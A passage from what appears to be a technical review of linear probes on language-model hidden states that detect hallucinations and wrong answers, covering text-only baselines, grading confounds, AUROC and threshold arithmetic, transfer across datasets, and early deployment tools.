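On two ordinary trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the models' results are no longer similar. Llama's correctness probe beat the strongest text baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. These tests used equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and counted refusals as incorrect. Llama refuses 63% of PopQA questions and Qwen under 2%, so Kazei repeated the comparison without refusals.

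| Dataset | Model | Strongest text baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 79.2% | +3.3 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6% | 82.4% | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 69.4% | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5% | 74.2% | +17.7 |

Most of Llama's margin remains. Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden states hold much richer information about correctness than Qwen's, and that a lower text baseline doesn't explain the difference. But on PopQA, the two models' probes are only 3 points apart while their text baselines are 14 points apart, so most of the difference in margin comes from the baselines. Llama also had only 102 examples of each kind, compared with 355 for Qwen, which may have lowered its word-frequency baseline. Small samples can't fully explain Llama's larger margin, because a larger Qwen model had a margin of just 5.8 points with 129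 examples of each kind.

None of this makes Llama's result unimportant. Its mistakes are hard to predict from the questions, and the probe predicts them anyway.

The probe also works across datasets for Llama, but not for Gemma or Qwen. Kazei trained it on ConfabQA, PopQA or TriviaQA and applied it to the other two without refitting. For Llama, its accuracy averaged 18.9 points above always guessing the most common label within a dataset and 15.2 points above on the others, so it kept about 81% of its lead. The lead fell from 13.1 to −7.0 points for Gemma and from 8.7 to −1.2 for Qwen. These leads are only over guessing the most common label. The transfer test also counted refusals as wrong, so some of what carries over in Llama may be its readiness to refuse. The failures in Gemma and Qwen could be partly due to the probe's decision threshold, since Gemma's worst transfer was 38% accurate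 on a dataset where always guessing the most common label gets 80%.

Kazei suggests that Llama's training explains the signal. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had confidently answered wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. Testing it would require changing that training stage within one model family.

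### Answers that give themselves away

When a probe reads the answer as well as the question, the answer's style becomes another confound. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) traces part of this problem to grading. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference, and count anything below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris", one of the nine words matches, so precision is 1/9, recall is 1 and the score is 0.2. This is below the threshold, so the grader marks a correct answer as wrong because of its length.

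Any detector that responds to length then appears to find errors. One score, based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B on Google search questions when ROUGE graded the answers, but only 0.58 when GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers. Simple measures of length did about as well as some elaborate detectors. A probe at the end of the question could benefit too, because the hidden state there carries information about how long the reply will be.

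The problem is more serious in benchmarks that supply their own false answers. Four of the six datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used put ready-made answers in the prompt. As a control, they measured the overlap in wording between false answers and reference answers, without using a language model. The table compares this control with two probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one that reads changes in the hidden state between layers and one that reads a single layer at the last token.

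| Dataset | Answers in the prompt | Text similarity | Probe on changes between layers | Probe on one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On HaluEval, the probe on changes between layers did no better than text similarity. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, that probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the drop to the missing answer text. That probably explains most of it, but the task also changed, since false answers that ChatGPT wrote may be easier to recognise than the model's own mistakes. A text artefact also doesn't guarantee a high probe score, as the results on the legal questions show.

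HaluBench is the paper's best evidence that probes can work. The two probes scored between 0.77 and 0.94 across 12 models. I'd be cautious about calling this result free of artefacts, because the paper reports 0.77 for text similarity on HaluBench in one place and implies about 0.50 in another. The RAGTruth figures are also inconsistent, since the text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 but the results include one at 0.78.

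This is a reason to be cautious about a nearly perfect score on HaluEval. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 for linear probes on the benchmark's question-answering part, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. HaluEval supplied a true and a false answer to each question. The model read one of them after a passage of background knowledge, and the probe read the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The comparison includes no text-only baseline.

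One of Aiersilan's results may reflect a surface cue. In the first layer, the spread of the last token's attention separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the passage when the passage supports the answer. But a longer answer also gives the model more tokens to spread its attention over, so a difference in length between true and false answers could produce the same separation.

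Aiersilan's method, which scored 0.997, is much like the single-layer probe that scored 0.54 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test. The two studies used different models and arranged the prompts differently, so the scores don't contradict each other, but the large gap shows that the set-up matters a lot. Training a classifier on the text of Aiersilan's answers would be a simple way to find out what the 0.997 reflects. Text similarity isn't a full substitute for that test, because it uses the reference answer, which the probe may not use.

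### Reading recall instead of truth

A probe could pass a text-only test without detecting truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* concludes that hidden states mainly reflect recall, because its probes did poorly on errors that came from a familiar association, such as the one between Obama and Chicago.

The researchers looked for the reason in the model's processing. In LLaMA-3-8B, hidden states at the name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The model also passed on much more information from the name for correct answers and associated errors. Within each group, the cosine similarity between hidden states at the last token started at about 0.9. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. Unassociated errors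 stay close together because they carry little information about the subject to tell them apart, and this makes them easy for a probe to find.

This pattern follows partly from how the errors were sorted, but corrupting the hidden states directly produced it too. Like the probes, output probabilities detected unassociated errors (AUROC 0.86) but not associated ones (0.49, about chance).

The word "mainly" in the paper's conclusion is justified, because the best probe was still above chance on associated errors, even in Mistral, where it scored 0.63. It is unclear whether the probe is detecting truth in these cases, because some kinds of question, such as those about birthplaces, may attract more of these errors. The paper has no baseline that reads the whole question.

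This also complicates the distinction between reading the model and reading only the question. Whether a model recalls a fact is a property of the model, but it depends heavily on how famous the subject is, which is why Wikipedia page views did nearly as well as the probes on the easy errors.

### Probes that beat the text baselines

Some studies find a large advantage for hidden states. *FactCheckmate* (2024) used them to predict wrong answers before generation with more than 70% accuracy, while a classifier given only the questions stayed close to 50%. The classifier's low score rules out the simpler cues it could have learned, but it may have scored 50% because it was bad at judging difficulty. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that the difficulty of the questions didn't contribute.

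Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, deliberately made the task hard for text baselines. They trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. One test question mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the question already contains the answer.

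On 220 questions with misleading wording like this, probes on four models got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time. The figure was 36% to 39% for classifiers using word frequencies, short strings of letters or a sentence encoder. The gap was smaller on ordinary questions, where the probes scored 93% to 95% and the other classifiers scored 83% to 86%.

So hidden states can hold much more about a question than its surface wording reveals. But these labels are properties of the question, and Choo and colleagues used other language models to check them from the text alone. A strong enough reader of the question could therefore match or beat the probes. The study is good evidence that probes do more than count words, but it gives no evidence about whether a model knows what it knows.

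The Llama results on PopQA and TriviaQA come closer to supporting the stronger claim, that probes read the model and not only the question, because the labels depend on which questions the model answers correctly. But the baselines used word counts and simple features, so a better question-only classifier might still narrow the gap with the probes.

### Controls for a convincing study

No single baseline deals with all of these problems. A study that claims to read a model's knowledge of its own limits should include most of the following:

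- **A strong text reader.** Word frequencies are a minimum. A sentence encoder and a fine-tuned language model, trained on the same labels and the same split, set a fairer standard.
- **A fair way to combine features.** *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a trap here. With 24,576 numbers from hidden states and only a handful of surface features, the surface features got almost no weight, so the combined probe scored like one with hidden states alone. Compressing the hidden states first and adding the surface features afterwards solved this.
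- **Questions that break up the obvious cues.** Obscure old facts do this for dates. Researchers can also test within a topic or difficulty level. Subtracting a single feature, as Di Cicco did with prompt length, leaves the other cues in place.
- **Splits that keep related items together.** Both answers to a question belong on the same side of the split, as do questions from one template. ConfabQA draws on 21 template files, and Kazei didn't group the splits by file.
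- **The model's own answers, graded twice.** Ready-made answers test a different ability. Refusals need a separate label from wrong answers, and a second grader can show whether the result depends on the first.
- **An honest choice of layer.** The test questions shouldn't determine the layer, and a run with shuffled labels should go through the same selection.
- **The next-word probabilities.** A refusal probe has to beat these before it can count as more than a detector of the opening word.
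- **Controls for difficulty that don't rely on a list of features.** Researchers can compare right and wrong answers to the same question, or see whether another model's hidden states predict the errors equally well.
- **Separate scores for errors about familiar subjects.** An average over all errors can look good even if the probe misses most of the convincing ones.
- **More than one model family and dataset.** With the same code, Kazei would have found almost nothing beyond the text in Qwen on obscure questions and a large signal in Llama on PopQA.

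## How well a probe score sorts known questions from unknown ones

An AUROC of 0.80 isn't enough to work out how many wrong answers a probe would catch or how many right ones it would flag by mistake, because both numbers also depend on the threshold and on how often the model is wrong.

### From AUROC to errors caught

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 200 of them wrongly, and a probe gives higher scores to answers that are more likely to be wrong. Assume that the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of wrong answers have the same spread but a higher mean, d. Then

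AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For an AUROC of 0.80 and a threshold that flags 10% of right answers, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Φ reaches 0.80 at 0.842, so d = 0.842 × √2 ≈ 1.19.
2. Only 10% of right answers score above 1.28, so the threshold is 1.28.
3. The average wrong answer scores 1.19, which is 0.09 below the threshold, so the probe catches Φ(−0.09) ≈ 46% of wrong answers.
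4. That is about 93 of the 200 wrong answers, at the cost of flagging 80 of the 800 right ones.

With an AUROC of 0.95, d is 2.33, and the probe catches Φ(2.33 − 1.28) ≈ 85% of wrong answers. The table also includes the case where the model gets only 50 questions wrong.

| AUROC | Wrong answers | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
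| 0.80 | 200 | 93 | 80 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 170 | 80 | 68% |
| 0.80 | 50 | 23 | 95 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 43 | 95 | 31% |

The same probe looks much worse on the more accurate model, because there are fewer errors to find and more right answers to flag by mistake. Whether that matters depends on what a flag does. Running 95 unnecessary document searches may be acceptable if it catches 23 errors, but if a flag makes the model decline to answer, users lose 95 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones.

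AUROC also changes little near the top of its range even when probes differ a lot, as Sadeghi and Becker point out when they compare probes across models. If d falls by a third, from 2.66 to 1.77, AUROC drops only from 0.97 to 0.90, but the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate drops from 92% to 69%.

### Why a ranking can survive when the threshold fails

If every hidden state in a new dataset is shifted by the same vector v, perhaps because the questions are longer, every score from a linear probe with weights w shifts by w·v. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but a threshold chosen on the old dataset is now off by w·v.

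In the example with 200 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.80, suppose all scores rise by 1. The old threshold now catches 164 wrong answers but also flags 311 right ones. If all scores fall by 1, it catches 28 wrong answers and flags 9 right ones. Probes for missing answers had this problem until researchers reset their thresholds. Similarly, P(IK) trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities.

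A change in the error rate causes a separate problem, even if right and wrong answers keep the same score distributions. If a fraction π of the answers was wrong in the old dataset and π′ is wrong in the new one, a calibrated probability has to change so that

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose half the old answers were wrong and the probe gives an answer a 50% chance of being wrong, or odds of 1. If only 10% of the new answers are wrong, the odds fall to 1/9, so the same score means a 10% chance of being wrong.

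Setting a new threshold takes labelled examples. With 100 right answers from the new dataset, we can choose a threshold that flags 10 of them, but the true false-alarm rate could easily be from about 4% to 16% because of sampling error.

The ranking can also get worse when the data changes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested probes that judge proposed answers to medical exam questions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the probes on textbook-style wording, then changed one thing at a time. AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new medical specialties and 0.10 on other writing styles, such as clinical notes and casual messages. On two other exam datasets, it fell by 0.12 and 0.21. Differences in question format didn't explain the larger drop, and changing the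 threshold can't fix it.

### Good scores on average, weak ones where errors are rare

Rare errors are a problem for a probe that otherwise does well. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked every statement that the supplied documents don't support. A separate "observer" model, not the one that wrote the answer, processes the documents, the question and the finished answer. Each probe is a logistic regression on the observer's middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens.

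This design works even when the answer comes from a closed model. The score measures whether the observer's hidden states reflect a mismatch between the answer and the documents, so it can't show what the closed model knew. Rathmayr and colleagues say they know of no earlier probe on a separate evaluator, although *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) also describes a linear probe on an observer model.

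The probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 with four observers, on 2,700 answers by six models. Asking the same observers directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728, though the researchers tried only one prompt.

The pooled AUROC somewhat overstates a probe's performance. The six models' rates of unsupported answers range from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a probe can raise its pooled AUROC just by giving higher scores to answers from the less reliable models. The best observer's AUROC was 0.894 on the pooled set but averaged 0.857 when calculated separately for each model's answers.

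At the default threshold of 0.5, this probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the whole set. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave unsupported answers about 10% of the time, F1 was about 0.40. Rathmayr and colleagues advise users to set their own threshold if their error rate differs from RAGTruth's. That is sensible, but the threshold may not be the main cause of the low F1. AUROC was also lower for these two models, at 0.811 and 0.824, and F1 falls when errors are rare even if the probe catches the same share of them.

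The normal model from the worked example gives a rough estimate of how much a new threshold could help. With those AUROCs and error rates, the best F1 at any threshold would be about 0.40 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the probe is already close to that. However, the normal model may be too pessimistic. It would have predicted an F1 of at most 0.49 when the probe's score was averaged with a text-based detector's score, but the measured values were 0.56 to 0.58.

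### Is a correct answer within reach?

A model that gives a wrong answer might have given the right one on another attempt. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether a probe at the end of the question can identify such cases. They gave three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 4,000 questions from PopQA, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and used the greedy answer and five samples to sort the questions as follows:

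| Greedy answer | Sampled answers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Any | Correct |
| Wrong | At least one is correct | Error with a reachable answer |
| Wrong | None correct, at most two repeat the greedy answer | Uncertain error |
| Wrong | None correct, exactly three repeat it | Unnamed middle group |
| Wrong | None correct, at least four repeat it | Confident error |
| "I don't know" | At least one is correct | Abstention with a reachable answer |
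| "I don't know" | None correct | Abstention without one |

The probe was trained to separate questions where at least one of the six answers was correct from questions where none was. The baseline was the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

Across all questions, the probe beat entropy by 0.15 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 in Gemma 3 12B. In Qwen3.5-9B both scored about 0.88, although another table in the paper lists the Qwen probe at 0.945. But the models declined to answer 57% to 78% of the questions, so the probe may in large part be detecting when a model is about to say "I don't know".

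Among wrong answers alone, the probe separated errors with a reachable answer from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.64. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, the probe would catch about 20% of the target cases at a 10% false-alarm rate, while random flagging would catch 10%. The probe still did better than entropy in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen.

There are several likely reasons for this weak result:

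- Errors with a reachable answer were rare. There were 71 for Llama, 33 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma, so the estimates are very uncertain.
- The labels are noisy, because five samples often miss a correct answer that the model gives only occasionally.
- Abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the training examples with no correct answer. The probe mostly learned to tell questions the model declines from questions it gets right, which is of little use when every answer is wrong. Sadeghi and Becker didn't train a probe on wrong answers alone.

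The entropy was better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. This is expected because the two classes differ in how often the model repeats its answer, which its output probabilities directly determine.

Confident errors were also much harder to turn into abstentions. Pushing the hidden states towards "unknown" raised the models' abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones. The difference isn't specific to that direction, since a random push of comparable size also affected uncertain errors more, though the gap was much smaller.

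### Invented names in long answers

Most of the probes so far give one score per question or answer. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some of them invented, so a single score isn't very useful. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead scored each name, date and citation as the model wrote it.

The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet label every such item in thousands of long answers by searching the web. They then trained a linear probe on a late layer to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented item. An item's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because often only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". They also trained a version with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters improve detection but change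 the model, so this version isn't a pure test of what the original hidden states contain.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers, with semantic entropy (the spread of meanings among sampled answers) for comparison.

| Method | AUROC | Invented items caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

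The normal model predicts 72% for the probe with adapters, which matches the measurement, and 61% for the linear probe. On maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B, however, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71 and caught only 16% of errors, half the 32% that the normal model predicts. On the same problems with the 70B model, the linear probe caught more errors at this false-alarm rate than the probe with adapters (69% compared with 65%), despite having a slightly lower AUROC. Anyone choosing between probes should therefore compare them at the false-alarm rate they plan to use.

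Long answers also make false alarms more noticeable. If a probe wrongly flags 10% of correct names, an answer with 20 correct names will have two false warnings on average. If the mistakes are independent, only about 12% of such answers will have no false warnings.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into text based on Wikipedia, their labelling method found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged items as wrong. A person who checked 50 items agreed with 84% of the labels.

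The probes transferred well between models. A probe trained on one model usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of its original score when applied to another model's answers. This suggests that the probes mostly detect something other than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. They may be responding to signs in the text that the answer is made up, or to whether the model reading it recognises the facts.

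Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer and replacing it with "I don't know" whenever the probe scored any token above a threshold. Without this intervention, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and got less than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on attempted questions, but a threshold strict enough to meaningfully reduce invented answers also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers conclude that the probes aren't reliable enough for production use.

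### Towards use in products

No published results from 2026 seem to show how well a probe for invented names works on a model in public use. The closest work offers tools for deployment or uses probes during training.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for 29 open models. The probes are built into common software for running these models, and each slows generation by less than 0.5%. Each probe is a small attention network that reads three of the model's layers and scores every token for harmful content and for hallucination. For the company's Ling-3.0-flash model, the hallucination score had an average AUROC of 0.80 on six sets of ready-made answers and 0.73 on seven sets of questions that the model answered freely. The datasets differ, so free generation may not explain the whole drop. AUROC on the freely answered sets ranged from 0.49, about chance, on a set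 of hard reasoning tasks to 0.86 on questions about a passage.

These scores are for whole answers, not individual names. The report's false-alarm rate of about 0.01% on ordinary requests is for detecting harmful responses, not hallucinations.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes for invented claims to train Gemma 3 12B (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). One probe finds factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each is invented. When the second probe flags a claim as likely invented, the model has to keep, withdraw or correct it. Further probes score the repairs, and the model is rewarded for good ones. They report 58% fewer hallucinations than in the original model.

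Most of the 58-point gain requires the probes to keep running after training. The trained model inventing less on its own accounted for 10 points, and the repairs themselves accounted for 13. The other 35 came from inserting the repairs while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
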